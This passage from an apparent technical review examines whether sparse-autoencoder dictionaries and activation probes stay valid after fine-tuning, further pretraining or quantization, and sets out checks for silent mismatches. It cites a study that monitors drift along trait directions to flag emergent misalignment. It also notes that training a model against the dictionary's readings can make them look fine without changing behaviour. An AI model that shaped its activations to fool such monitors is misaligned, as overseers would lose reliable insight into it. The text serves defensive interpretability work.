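It is never negative, because Pₜ is the best projection for the new activations.

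The formula becomes simple in two dimensions, with a dictionary that keeps one direction. Choose coordinates along the new model's main directions, so that Σₜ has the variances λ₁ and λ₂ on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, with λ₁ the larger. Pₜ then keeps the first coordinate and drops the second. The old direction is (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the angle between the old and new main directions. The diagonal entries of P₀ are cos²θ and sin²θ, which gives

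Sₜ = λ₁(1 − cos²θ) − λ₂ sin²θ = (λ₁ − λ₂) sin²θ

If the variances grow but the main direction stays the same, θ is zero and so is the penalty. A JumpReLU dictionary could still get worse, because larger activations push more features over their thresholds.

For small angles, sin²θ is roughly θ², so doubling the angle quadruples the penalty. The penalty therefore depends heavily on whether successive updates turn the direction the same way. The table shows an invented case with variances of 9 and 1 and a turn of 10° per update. A fully adapted dictionary would have an FVU of 0.10 throughout.

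| Updates | FVU if every turn goes the same way | Average FVU if each turn goes either way at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.57 | 0.21 |

After one update, the two cases look the same, and the frozen dictionary appears to work almost as well as it did before. A successful transfer across one update is therefore weak evidence that the dictionary will still work after the fifth.

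A single dictionary for a whole series of checkpoints is best trained near the middle, provided that the changes are spread evenly. If every turn goes the same way, a dictionary from the original model is 50° off by the fifth update, with an FVU of 0.57. A dictionary trained on the checkpoint after the second update is never more than 30° off, so its FVU never exceeds 0.30.

In the simplified model, the damage removed by adapting the dictionary equals the staleness penalty on the self-trained model minus the penalty on the control. In the experiment, further training of the dictionary removed most of the damage to reconstruction, so most of it was staleness. The self-trained models' activations had moved further from the dictionary, but they were not much harder to reconstruct once the dictionary had adapted.

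Unlike the simplified SAE, a real one usually has features that span the whole residual stream, so when it is frozen, its errors come from activating unsuitable features, not from lacking a direction altogether. It also keeps its old offset when the average activation shifts, which adds an error that the formula leaves out. Gupte and colleagues therefore use the formula to explain why frozen dictionaries decay, not to predict by how much.

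### Fixed directions during fine-tuning

Over a short fine-tune, a few fixed directions can be enough to track how a model changes. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) calculated seven directions in each of four chat models, for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. They trained LoRA adapters for the models on narrow sets of examples, some harmful and some harmless. Every ten steps, they measured how far the average activation on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each of the original directions.

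A regression on these seven numbers predicted how often the model would give misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. On three held-out datasets, the regression missed about 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged about 5 of 251 safe ones. It also did better than a monitor based on SAE features.

The regression was fitted to fine-tuned checkpoints whose behaviour was already known, so it could work even if the old directions had changed meaning, for example if the "honesty" direction had come to represent something else. Harmless training also moved the activations considerably, and the monitor needed the pattern across all seven directions to distinguish it from harmful training.

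Evenly spaced checkpoints can miss most of the drift because it can happen early in a run. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of adapters, the movement reached its full size within ten steps. Most of the late-layer drift in Chopra's fine-tunes also came early. A dictionary from the middle of such a run may therefore be almost as far from the original model as one from the end.

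### How far back a dictionary reaches in pretraining

The model changes too much in early pretraining for a dictionary from the final checkpoint to work on early ones. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, fitted sparse dictionaries to the rows of the unembedding matrix instead of to activations. This matrix has one row per token and converts the model's last activation into a score for every token. An SAE for the final checkpoint of Pythia-160M reconstructed the final matrix well but failed on early checkpoints. Training a separate SAE for each of 32 checkpoints fixed this, but these SAEs used 11% to 14% of their features per row, compared with 1.9% to 3.5% for a dictionary trained jointly on all the checkpoints.

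The failure probably occurs because the matrix changes so much early in training. In three Pythia models, it reorganised most between step 512 and about step 1,600 of 143,000. In Pythia-160M, word categories such as animals also became detectable in the rows around this time. After step 10,000 the changes were much smoother, and averaging the neighbouring checkpoints gave a good estimate of a missing one. The exception was Pythia-1B, whose matrix changed abruptly near step 116,000. The same kind of estimate explained only 36% of the variance at a nearby checkpoint.

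Aligning the coordinates of two checkpoints can reduce accuracy. At step 1,000, Pythia-1B scored the verb form that agreed with the subject higher in 80% of test sentences. When He and colleagues applied the final unembedding matrix to the same activations, accuracy rose to 92.5%. They then rotated the final matrix to match the early one as closely as possible, and accuracy fell to 56.6% (chance is 50%). Presumably the rotation that best matched all the tokens on average misaligned the few directions that separate "is" from "are". A mapped dictionary could fail on individual features in the same way.

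Abrupt changes can also happen late in training without showing up in the model's predictions. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs at seven checkpoints of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. In the last layer of the smaller model, the number of active features fell from 612 at step 80,000 to 39 at step 120,000, while the model's loss kept improving. The activations had collapsed into far fewer dimensions. At the final checkpoint, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction did more harm than replacing them with their average. Training the SAE on ten times as much data made its reconstruction only about as good as the average.

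This collapse would almost certainly also break a dictionary from step 80,000, so the number of training steps between two checkpoints is a poor guide to whether a dictionary will transfer between them.

### Matching features between separately trained dictionaries

Stecher and colleagues trained a new dictionary at each checkpoint, rather than transferring one, and matched the features afterwards. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, they ran both models on the same 20,000 tokens and correlated the activity of every old feature with that of every new one. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one assignment with the highest total correlation, and accepted a pair if its correlation was at least 0.5. They counted a feature as surviving for as long as it had an accepted match at each successive checkpoint.

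They divided the features at step 1,000 into quarters by how broadly they fired. The table shows how many survived to step 143,000:

| Model | Broadest quarter | Narrowest quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 43% | 0.6% |
| Pythia-410M | 38% | 0.4% |

About 50 features in each model were stable at four or more of the six checkpoints after the start. Their firing patterns at step 1,000 already resembled the final ones, but their writing directions were close to random and kept turning for most of training. Stecher and colleagues took the final dictionaries for Pythia-160M and replaced these features' writing directions with the ones from step 1,000. The loss rose by 0.96, about as much as when they removed the features (0.90).

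If this is right, a label can be accurate long before the feature's direction settles. A frozen dictionary would fail on such a feature, but a linear map might recover it if many directions turned together. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also turn features' writing directions without changing what the features respond to, but they did not test this. The 50 features are also not typical of those an auditor would look for. In Pythia-160M, nearly all of the loss from removing them came from features with unclear labels, many of which fired on broken characters and fragments of text.

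The survival rates reflect both changes in the model and accidental differences between the dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose showed in 2025 that SAEs that differ only in random seed learn partly different features from the same activations. Some features would therefore have no match, and appear to have died, even if the model had not changed.

These false deaths accumulate over a chain of matches. Suppose two SAEs trained on the same checkpoint match on 80% of their features, and failures are independent from one link to the next. Over the five links between step 1,000 and step 143,000, only 33% of features would seem to survive, even if the model never changed. A match rate of 36% per link would likewise produce the 0.6% survival rate for narrow features without any change in the model.

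This problem probably affects narrow features more. A feature that fires on 0.5% of 20,000 tokens fires only 100 times, so a few differences can push the correlation below 0.5. Two SAEs may also divide a specialised concept in different ways. In Borobia and colleagues' pruning study, where the dictionaries probably shared a starting point, rare features survived most often, so how the dictionaries are trained may determine which features seem to last.

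Stecher and colleagues repeated their analysis with other seeds, and the number of long-lived features varied by at most 12%. The number is therefore reproducible, but the features themselves may differ between seeds. A better control would be to train two SAEs on the same checkpoint and match their features by the same rule. Only a match rate between checkpoints below that baseline would be evidence that the model changed.

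### How much two dictionaries of the same model disagree

Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured the disagreement on an unchanged model. Li trained SAEs at layers 3 and 4 of Pythia-70M from six random seeds, and trained two more that differed only in the order of their training data. For each run, Li calculated an attribution graph, a matrix of how strongly each feature at layer 3 affects each feature at layer 4. Li then tried to rebuild one run's graph from another's, either by pairing features one to one or by writing each feature as a weighted sum of up to 32 features from the other run. The score is the share of the graph's squared size that this recovers:

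| Difference between the runs | One-to-one matching | Sparse combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and data order | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| Data order only | 0.35 | 0.64 |

The combinations have more freedom to fit, but random combinations of the same size did worse for every pair of runs. Only 20% of writing directions had a close counterpart in a single feature of the other run. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the runs dividing the same directions differently. Errors at either layer lower the scores, so the scores don't measure the share of features that match.

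Across a series of checkpoints, one-to-one matching would therefore count many features as lost even though the new dictionary could still express them as combinations. Sparse combinations would measure change in the model more fairly, but they do not solve the labelling problem, because a new feature that corresponds to a mixture of five old ones cannot simply take over any of their labels.

Using one frozen dictionary avoids random differences between dictionaries, but the set of active features still exaggerates small changes. In five public pairs of TopK SAEs, Li reduced a single feature by 10% and checked which features were active at the next layer. The set of active features changed in 19% to 25% of cases, and in 74% to 89% when Li removed the feature completely. This strengthens the suspicion that features near the TopK cutoff account for some of the turnover that Galichin and colleagues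 found.

When a feature stops activating in a frozen dictionary, the model may have lost it, or the feature may have changed direction or split into several. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, therefore combine a frozen dictionary with separately trained ones. They apply the old SAE to another checkpoint and correlate each feature's activity with its original activity. They also find the best-matching feature in an SAE trained on that checkpoint, and keep the higher of the two correlations. This makes false reports of loss less likely, but the highest correlation among many candidates can be high by chance, so the method may overstate survival.

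The effect of depth also varies. In their image models, deeper layers stabilised earlier and more strongly than shallow ones, whereas in the self-trained Gemma the deepest layer drifted most. Training a model from scratch may affect the layers differently from training a finished one further.

### Chaining maps or mapping directly

Researchers could fit a linear map between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints and multiply the maps together. If A₁ maps activations from checkpoint 1 to checkpoint 0, A₂ maps them from checkpoint 2 to checkpoint 1, and so on, then the product A₁A₂…Aₜ maps them from checkpoint t to checkpoint 0. Alternatively, researchers could fit a single map directly from the newest checkpoint to the first.

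With plenty of paired activations, the direct map is at least as accurate as the chain on the kind of text used for fitting. This is because the chain is itself a linear map, and least squares finds the linear map with the smallest average error.

A chain of least-squares maps can shrink a coordinate more than a direct map from the first checkpoint to the last, depending on how the coordinate changes. Each map in the chain shrinks it further, as in a round trip. If the coordinate has the same variance at every checkpoint and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbours, a chain of five maps shrinks it to 59% of its size. If every step adds a lasting change unrelated to the earlier ones, the first and last checkpoints have a correlation of 0.59, and the direct map shrinks the coordinate just as much. But if each checkpoint only fluctuates around a stable value, the first and last still have a correlation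 of 0.9. The direct map then shrinks the coordinate only to 90% of its size, so the chain's extra shrinkage is avoidable.

Errors add up along a chain of rotations, although the chain does not shrink anything. In the invented example with variances of 9 and 1, suppose each of 25 rotations is off by 1°. If the errors go in random directions, the chain is off by about 5° and the FVU rises only from 0.100 to 0.106. If they all go in the same direction, the chain is off by 25° and the FVU rises to 0.243.

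Chaining makes more sense when paired activations are scarce. Neighbouring checkpoints are usually so similar that a strong penalty for departing from the identity does little harm, and each map then needs few pairs. The same penalty could hold a direct map between distant checkpoints too close to the identity. A chain also works if the first model is no longer available, as long as someone fitted each map while both of its checkpoints were available. But a developer who saves the first model's activations on a fixed set of texts can fit direct maps to all later checkpoints without keeping the model.

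A chain should carry activations from one checkpoint to the next, not feature codes. Li compared these options across layers of one model, predicting how a change at layer 3 would affect the features at layer 5. Predictions that passed through the features at layer 4 had a median error of at least 0.88, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. A prediction that stayed in the residual stream had an error of 0.05. The dictionary at layer 4 dropped the part of the change it could not reconstruct, and a dictionary at an intermediate checkpoint would probably do the same. Multiplying the maps and applying the old dictionary once is safer.

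A feature's meaning can also change completely along a chain of matches without any link failing. Suppose a feature fires on the words January, February and March. At the next checkpoint its match fires on February to April, then on March to May, and finally on April to June. If the months are equally common, each link has a correlation of about 0.67, well above the threshold that Stecher and colleagues used. Yet the first and last features share no months, so the original label is now wrong. Stecher and colleagues guarded against this for their long-lived features by also comparing each checkpoint directly with the final one.

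## How a mismatch goes unnoticed, and which checks reveal it

In the invented example with the months, every link in the chain passed its correlation test, yet the feature got the wrong label. This is a silent mismatch, in which a transferred dictionary describes the new model incorrectly while the usual quality measures still look acceptable. Chemometricians face the same risk with sensors. *Cloning instruments, model maintenance and calibration transfer* notes that most published work stops after a first validation, although developers also need to prove that performance holds when conditions change. For a dictionary, this requires tests that target the specific ways the usual measures miss a mismatch.

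### Averages hide rare features

FVU and the spliced loss average over tokens, so a feature counts only in proportion to how often it fires. Suppose a feature fires on one token in 100,000 and, when it does, accounts for a quarter of a typical token's variance. Its share of the total variance is 0.00001 × 0.25, or 0.0000025, so destroying it in the transfer would raise an FVU of 0.2 to only 0.2000025. The test text may also be too short. The Mistral-7B test used about 256,000 tokens, on which such a feature would fire two or three times.

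A failure on a few tokens shows up in an average only when the errors are very large. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, which reported the first transfer tests in 2024, detected failures on fewer than 1% of activations because those activations had unusually large norms. A failure on a rare feature with activations of ordinary size would not have stood out.

Researchers can avoid this problem by testing important features one at a time, on text that should trigger them. For a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop", they might write 100 passages containing the phrase and 100 near misses with other uses of "stop". If the feature fires on all 100 passages containing the phrase, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of such passages. To show with the same confidence that the feature wrongly fires on fewer than one token in 100,000, they need about 300,000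 tokens of ordinary text without a single false alarm.

The passages should be new. The ones that activated the feature most strongly in the old model are a biased sample, because almost any disturbance lowers an extreme value.

### A shared component inflates cosine similarity

Two activations can have a high cosine similarity only because all activations in a layer share a large component. Suppose two activations share a component of length 10, each also has its own component of length 2, and all three components are at right angles to each other. The activations' dot product is 100 and each has a squared length of 104, so their cosine similarity is 100/104, or about 0.96. Without the shared component, it would be zero. This concern is realistic, since in Chopra's fine-tuned models the raw cosine never fell below 0.96 while the feature cosine fell as low as 0.557.

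The first correction is to subtract the old model's average activation from the activations of both model versions. Using the same average keeps any overall shift between them visible, which matters because a shift can push many features over their thresholds at once.

Centring is not enough if the size of the shared component varies between tokens, as it does when some activations are very large. Delisle and Tan therefore also remove the first principal component, because it too hides errors in the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). For the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, the FVU outside this component was about 2.1 times the overall FVU.

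Even after these corrections, a high cosine similarity only justifies further testing. The next test should compare the features' activity in both versions token by token.

### Equal reconstructions from different features

People who adapt a dictionary or fit a map usually judge the result by its reconstruction error. The simplified dictionary behind the staleness penalty shows why this error cannot reveal what happened to single features. Let the columns of W be k directions of unit length, all at right angles to one another. The code and the reconstruction of a centred activation x are

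z = Wᵀx

x̂ = Wz = WWᵀx

Now replace W with W′ = WR, where R is any k × k rotation, so that RRᵀ = I. The new reconstruction is

x̂′ = W′W′ᵀx = WRRᵀWᵀx = WWᵀx = x̂

The reconstruction of every activation stays the same, so the FVU and the spliced loss do too. But the code becomes z′ = Rᵀz, and each of its entries mixes the old features. A probe on the whole code loses no accuracy, because the weights Rᵀa give the same score on z′ as the weights a gave on z. Gupte and colleagues use this argument to explain why, in the self-trained Pythia, probes on all the features kept their accuracy while probes on only a few lost it.

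For example, suppose z₁ separates two classes whose averages lie two standard deviations either side of the cut-off. A probe on z₁ alone is right 97.7% of the time. Let z₂ have the same spread but contain no information about the classes. After a 45° rotation, a probe on either coordinate alone is right 92.1% of the time, while a probe on both is still right 97.7% of the time. If a rotation spread the signal evenly over 16 coordinates, a probe on any one of them would be right only 69% of the time.

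Sparsity rules out most rotations. A code with one active feature has two after the 45° rotation, and a TopK dictionary that can keep only one of them loses half of the squared length. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that under ideal conditions no ambiguity remains except the order and scale of the features. Their result requires perfect reconstruction and the spark condition, which holds if two different codes with at most K active features never give the same reconstruction. It also requires varied data. With M features, the theorem guarantees uniqueness from a suitable set of

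K × (number of ways to choose K features from M)²

codes. For 16,384 features with 64 active, that is about 10³⁶³, so no real training set comes close.

The guarantee may require more data than necessary. In a synthetic test with 16 true features, three of them active at a time, Song and colleagues used 50,000 data points, although the theorem requires 940,800. TopK dictionaries still recovered the true directions with an average cosine similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for dictionaries trained with the older penalty. On activations from a real language model, matched features from separate TopK runs had an average cosine similarity of about 0.80.

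A stable set of writing directions does not guarantee a stable code. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that for some dictionaries a second encoder can match the reconstruction accuracy of the first and yet activate different features on some inputs. This result is especially relevant to frozen dictionaries, whose writing directions never change. The code becomes nearly unique if features that occur together point in sufficiently different directions. More precisely, for any z that uses only the features active in two observed codes, the dictionary D should roughly preserve its length:

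(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

The proof requires a wide range of feature combinations. Researchers can measure δ for a finished dictionary, but they should measure it again on the new model because fine-tuning can jointly activate features that rarely activated together before.

Paulo and Belrose found in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) that two dictionaries for Llama 3 8B, trained from different random seeds, shared only 30% of their features. Training can also favour the wrong features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) explains that a dictionary can lower its reconstruction error by mixing features that tend to occur together. A dictionary adapted on a narrow set of conversations might do this more, because many concepts will occur together in those conversations.

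*Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) compares a standard dictionary with one whose encoder scores features by their cosine with the activation. The two dictionaries reconstructed activations equally well, but the best single feature classified text with an accuracy of 0.667 in the standard dictionary and 0.813 in the cosine-based one. A language model judged their features about equally easy to interpret, so neither reconstruction nor automated interpretation would have revealed the difference.

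Sparse probing, the test with one to five features that Gupte and colleagues used, can reveal such a change. Researchers should choose the best feature for each task on the old model and keep that choice for the new one. If they choose again, they may pick a different feature, which would keep accuracy high even though the old label has become wrong. If accuracy falls for the single feature but not for a probe on the whole code, the information has moved or spread to other features. If both fall, the dictionary no longer captures it.

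### New directions that end up in the reconstruction error

A frozen dictionary can only output combinations of its existing decoder directions. If fine-tuning adds a signal that no combination of a few of these directions can represent, much of that signal ends up in the reconstruction error, where people don't usually look for features.

Adapters may add many such signals. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, dictionaries trained on the adapters' effects in Gemma 2 9B had directions that hardly resembled those of the base dictionary. Each new direction's best match had a cosine of only 0.07 on average, and at most 0.02% of the new directions had a match above 0.7. An average of 0.07 is hardly better than chance, since the best of 16,384 random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.066. The paper describes it as slightly better than chance, but puts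 chance at zero. Either the adapters wrote along directions unrelated to any single feature in the base dictionary, or many of the new directions barely moved from their random starting points during training.

The chemists' statistics Q and T² help because they apply to single tokens. Suppose the activations have an average squared length of 100 after centring, and the dictionary fails to reconstruct an average of 20 of this. Fine-tuning then adds a signal with a squared length of 36 to one token in 1,000. If the dictionary misses the signal entirely, Q rises from 20 to 56 on those tokens, while the FVU across all tokens rises only from 0.2000 to 0.2003.

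T² detects the opposite case, in which the new model uses familiar directions at unusual strengths. It should be computed from the principal components of the reconstruction, not from the feature code, where rare features would inflate it even if nothing had changed. A feature that fires on a fraction p of tokens, always at the same strength, has a variance of about p times its squared strength. T² divides by variance, so each firing would add about 1/p, or 100,000 for the rare feature described earlier.

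Engineers who monitor factories use the two statistics together, as *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (2025) recommends. *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) treats a sample as normal only if both statistics stay below their 99% limits. Running two tests raises the overall false alarm rate, so *Real-time Monitoring of Functional Data* (2022) lowers the rate for each one. For an overall rate of 1%, each statistic gets a rate of 1 − √0.99, or about 0.5%.

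With these limits, about 10,000 of a million tokens will exceed one of them on the old model, so a single flagged token is weak evidence of a mismatch. Researchers should run the same text through both models, compare the share of flagged tokens, and read the passages where newly flagged tokens cluster. For a mapped dictionary, they should compute both Q and the FVU in the new model's coordinates.

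Q can also stay small if old features represent the new direction, as the cookery feature did for the French contract. In that case, more features are active than usual. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) reports that unfamiliar inputs need more features and often have a larger reconstruction error. A drop in the number of active features (L0) is also a warning. In Borobia and colleagues' study, magnitude pruning of 30% of Gemma 2 2B's weights reduced L0 from 89.4 to 52.9, while Wanda pruning raised it slightly to 93.1. L0 cannot change under TopK, so Q is more important for TopK dictionaries.

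### Text outside the map's fitting data

An alignment map can be perfect on the text used to fit it and wrong elsewhere. Suppose the first two coordinates of the new model's activations, y₁ and y₂, are always equal on ordinary web text, and the old model's first coordinate is x₁ = y₁. Least squares on this text doesn't determine how to divide the weight between y₁ and y₂. The pseudo-inverse divides it evenly and gives x₁ = ½y₁ + ½y₂, which fits the text with no error. If a harmful request then produces y = (3, 1), the map returns 2 instead of 3. Pulling the map towards the identity would give the right answer here, but only because this coordinate did not change between the models.

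Testing the map on random held-out tokens would not reveal the error, since they come from the same kind of text used to fit it. Researchers should instead hold out each type of prompt in turn, such as chat-template conversations, harmful requests, code or a particular language, and test the map on that type after fitting it on the others. The Greek steering direction that failed to transfer between Gemma models suggests that the error on a held-out type could be large.

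Each type of text also needs a baseline from the old dictionary on the old model. Without it, a researcher might blame the map for an error that the dictionary already made on conversations. Galichin and colleagues found that, for conversations, the change of text mattered more than the change of model.

Thresholds have the same weakness as maps. In a second anonymous submission from October 2026, cited by Shire and Kim, resetting a probe's threshold on harmless inputs after an update restored the false alarm rate only if those inputs came from the same population as the ones used to validate the original threshold.

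Shire and Kim also tested ways to detect that an update had at least doubled or halved a probe's false alarm rate. A rule based on changes in AUC caught only 1.9% of the affected cases. An estimate based on the mean and standard deviation of the probe's scores on stored harmless prompts caught 91.8% and correctly cleared 89.8% of the unaffected cases. A general test for any change in the scores caught even more but cleared only 54.3%. The estimate based on mean and standard deviation should also work for features if it uses their scores before the threshold is applied, but nobody appears to have tried this.

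### Inherited labels

A transferred dictionary keeps its old descriptions even if they are no longer true. Rechecking them is cheap compared with training a dictionary. At the prices Paulo and colleagues report for Llama 70b, scoring 16,384 descriptions would cost about $100.

The test passages should be selected using the new model's activations on the kind of text the auditor will inspect. They should include passages where the feature fires weakly and similar passages where it stays off, because an overly broad description can score well on strong examples alone. The baseline is the description's score on the old model with the same kind of text, since the description may have been poor from the start.

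An accurate description of when a feature fires does not establish what it does. *Recurrence Is Not Enough* (2026) searched the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 4B for features involved in translation. In each model, 22 features appeared in all four prompt and language combinations used in the search. The researchers then changed the strength of these features one at a time in 23 language configurations. Only one feature per model improved translation in the large majority of configurations. The other 21 may still matter in combination, which the study did not test.

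Comparing features' writing directions can't replace testing their effects either. *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) examined how pairs of features in Pythia-160M, one from the residual stream and one from a layer's update to it, predict a feature in the next layer. Removing the update feature had a strong effect in 38,125 cases. In 88% of these, both source features had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with the target feature, so a search for similar directions would have missed them. In a smaller check on Gemma 3 4B, the figure was 53.6%.

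Researchers therefore need to remove or amplify the feature in the new model. The intervention should leave everything else in the activation alone, including the part that the dictionary cannot reconstruct. If f is the feature's current activity and d its writing direction, they can set its activity to any value v with

y ← y + (v − f)d

Setting v to zero removes the feature. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) uses a similar intervention on quantized activations. It either zeroes a set of features or restores their values from the full-precision model, and it keeps the part of the activation that the dictionary does not model. The dictionary's reconstruction error therefore cannot distort the result, whereas it probably did when Borobia and colleagues removed features from a pruned model.

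Restoring old values would also be a good way to test whether drift between checkpoints affected behaviour. Researchers could set a drifted feature in the new model to the value it had in the old model on the same token. If the new model's answers moved back towards the old ones, the drift would have contributed to the change.

A large effect from removing a feature can still be misleading. In Delisle and Tan's dictionaries, about 1% of the features jointly reconstruct the dominant direction, and their remaining components cancel out. Removing one of these features disrupts that cancellation. In four models, this disruption accounted for 88% to 100% of the average damage from removing each of the 50 most important features. Features aligned with the dominant direction therefore need separate treatment, and all other results need a comparison with equally active random features.

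### Stable perplexity and changed features

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, not how it represents that text. It is computed from the average loss per token, which common tokens dominate. If a word occurs once in 100,000 tokens and the model's loss on it rises by 5 nats, perplexity rises by only 0.005%. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that heavily quantized small models still write rare words they can no longer define.

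The most direct evidence about features comes from *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026). Duan rounded the weights of Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B to between 8 and 4 bits with the simplest method, moving each weight to the nearest point on an evenly spaced grid. Duan then applied a released dictionary to the original and rounded versions of each model and correlated each feature's activity between the two versions on the same tokens, 200,000 for Pythia and 500,000 for Gemma. Duan classed a feature as surviving if its correlation was above 0.9, degraded if it was between 0.5 and 0.9, and damaged if it was below 0.5.

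The table shows the results for Gemma. Duan measured perplexity in separate blocks of 256 tokens, then repeated the measurement for three of the versions with a sliding window that gave the model more context.

| Bits per weight | Change in perplexity, blocks | Change in perplexity, sliding window | Survived | Degraded | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +2.6% | +0.8% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
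| 7 | −5.6% | −6.5% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 | +4.0% | −3.5% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 | +17.7% | not measured | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 | +46.1% | not measured | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |

At 7 bits, perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of the features had degraded. At 6 bits, almost half had degraded, and perplexity rose or fell by about 4% depending on how Duan measured it. A developer who chose the 7-bit version for its perplexity would have had no reason to suspect that the dictionary fit the model less well.

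The improvement may be an accident of the set-up. In the block test, the original Gemma had a perplexity of 459, compared with 68 for Pythia, which has about 30 times fewer parameters. Even with the sliding window, Gemma's perplexity was 46. The models use different tokenizers, so the comparison is inexact, but Gemma was probably not working normally, perhaps because the blocks lacked the start-of-text marker that it needs. Changing the weights of a model that is working badly can easily improve its predictions by chance. On Pythia, perplexity gave some warning, because it rose at every step, by 2.3% at 7 bits and 14.7% at 6 bits.

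The survival rates depend on the correlation cut-off. For Pythia at 6 bits, 80% of the features survived at a cut-off of 0.8, 62% at 0.9 and 44% at 0.95. Correlation also doesn't measure changes in scale. A feature that fired half as strongly on every token would still have a perfect correlation, but it might no longer trigger an alarm.

Duan scored only features that fired on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model, which excluded 56% of Gemma's features and 83% of Pythia's. The excluded features include all the very rare ones, which an average would also miss. Checking these rare features requires the trigger passages described earlier.

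In Pythia at 6 bits, 62% of the features survived at layer 4 but 99.95% at layer 2. Duan treats this as confirmation that the pattern is not specific to one layer. It also shows that perplexity is a poor guide to a particular dictionary, since both layers belong to the same model and so have the same perplexity.

Duan's results also suggest which features to test first. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peak activity, only 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. Four statistics from the original model predicted survival with an AUC of 0.97. Magnitude pruning that raised perplexity by a similar amount harmed largely the same features. These rankings may not carry over to fine-tuning, which can deliberately change strong features, whereas rounding disturbs everything a little.

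The findings seem to conflict with *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, where Duan's probes lost almost no accuracy after quantization to 8 or 4 bits, but that study used more careful quantization methods than simple rounding and measured how well probes ranked whole prompts. A probe can still separate two classes even when its scores on individual prompts are noisier. Most of the change in the features at 7 and 6 bits was also blurring, not destruction. *Saying, Not Knowing* suggests that a single blurred feature remains usable while tasks that combine many of them fail, but it does not test this inside a model.

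### An acceptance procedure

Researchers can run the checks in sequence, starting with the one that takes the least work. The first three can rule out the dictionary entirely or for one kind of text. The other five apply to single features, and researchers need them only for features they intend to use. All eight checks are reliable only if nobody trained the model against the dictionary's readings, because such training can improve the readings without changing the model's behaviour, and ordinary tests then no longer give the assurance they usually do.

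| Step | Accept if | Basis for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Reconstruction for each type of text | FVU outside the dominant direction, L0 and the rise in loss are within 10% of their values on the old model | Judgement |
| 2. Map, if there is one | It beats the frozen dictionary on every held-out type of prompt, and also beats maps from random rotations and shuffled pairs | Direct comparison, with no threshold to choose |
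| 3. Q and T² | At most 2% of tokens exceed limits that 1% exceeded on the old model | Statistics for the limits, judgement for the 2% |
| 4. Firing rates on stored ordinary text | Each feature fires between half and twice as often as before | Evidence from probes that the check works, judgement for the factor of two |
| 5. Feature activity on the same tokens | Correlation is above 0.9; recheck down to 0.5 and reject below | Judgement, following Duan |
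| 6. Trigger passages and single-feature probing | The feature fires on all 100 new passages, and probe accuracy falls by at most 2 points | Statistics for the confidence level, judgement for the tolerated errors |
| 7. Labels | The old description scores at most 5 points lower than on the old model | Judgement |
| 8. Effects | Removing or amplifying the feature has the expected effect, and a larger one than with random features | Evidence that the control is necessary, judgement for the size of the effect |

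Most of these numbers are judgement calls, because no study has measured how large a change in, say, correlation makes a label misleading. An auditor who uses a feature as an alarm for rare but serious behaviour should set stricter limits than someone exploring a model. A change in firing rate or activity does not prove that the transfer failed, because fine-tuning may have made a concept more common in the model's processing. Steps 6 to 8 are needed to distinguish the two.

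The control in step 8 matters because even partly random dictionaries can do well on such tests. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary dictionaries with versions whose encoder or decoder stayed at or near its random starting values. The ordinary dictionaries explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, but they were significantly better in only 21 of 30 on single-feature probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, which means changing a model's behaviour through the features. With three training runs per dictionary, the comparisons may have missed some real differences. Still, a good score on either test is weak evidence unless a random dictionary does clearly worse.

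Good scores also do not guarantee that a second training run would find the same features, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) concludes. In that paper, dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens scored close to one trained on 500 million. In one set, the best single feature had a probing accuracy of 0.775 after 5 million tokens and 0.807 after 500 million, and the share of loss recovered was 0.995 and 0.997. Because the features may differ, a team that replaces a failed dictionary with a new one has to check the labels from the beginning.

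A dictionary that fails at one step may still be useful. If it fails only on chat-template tokens, researchers can exclude those tokens, and if 50 features fail the label test, they can relabel or drop them. After each later update, they should repeat the tests against both the original model and the previous version.

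## Cheaper retraining and dictionaries trained on several checkpoints at once

When a transferred dictionary fails these checks or lacks the features an auditor needs, somebody has to train a new one. Training can start from the old dictionary or cover both versions of the model at once. Some of these methods also reveal changes that a frozen or mapped dictionary has no features for.

### Starting from an existing dictionary

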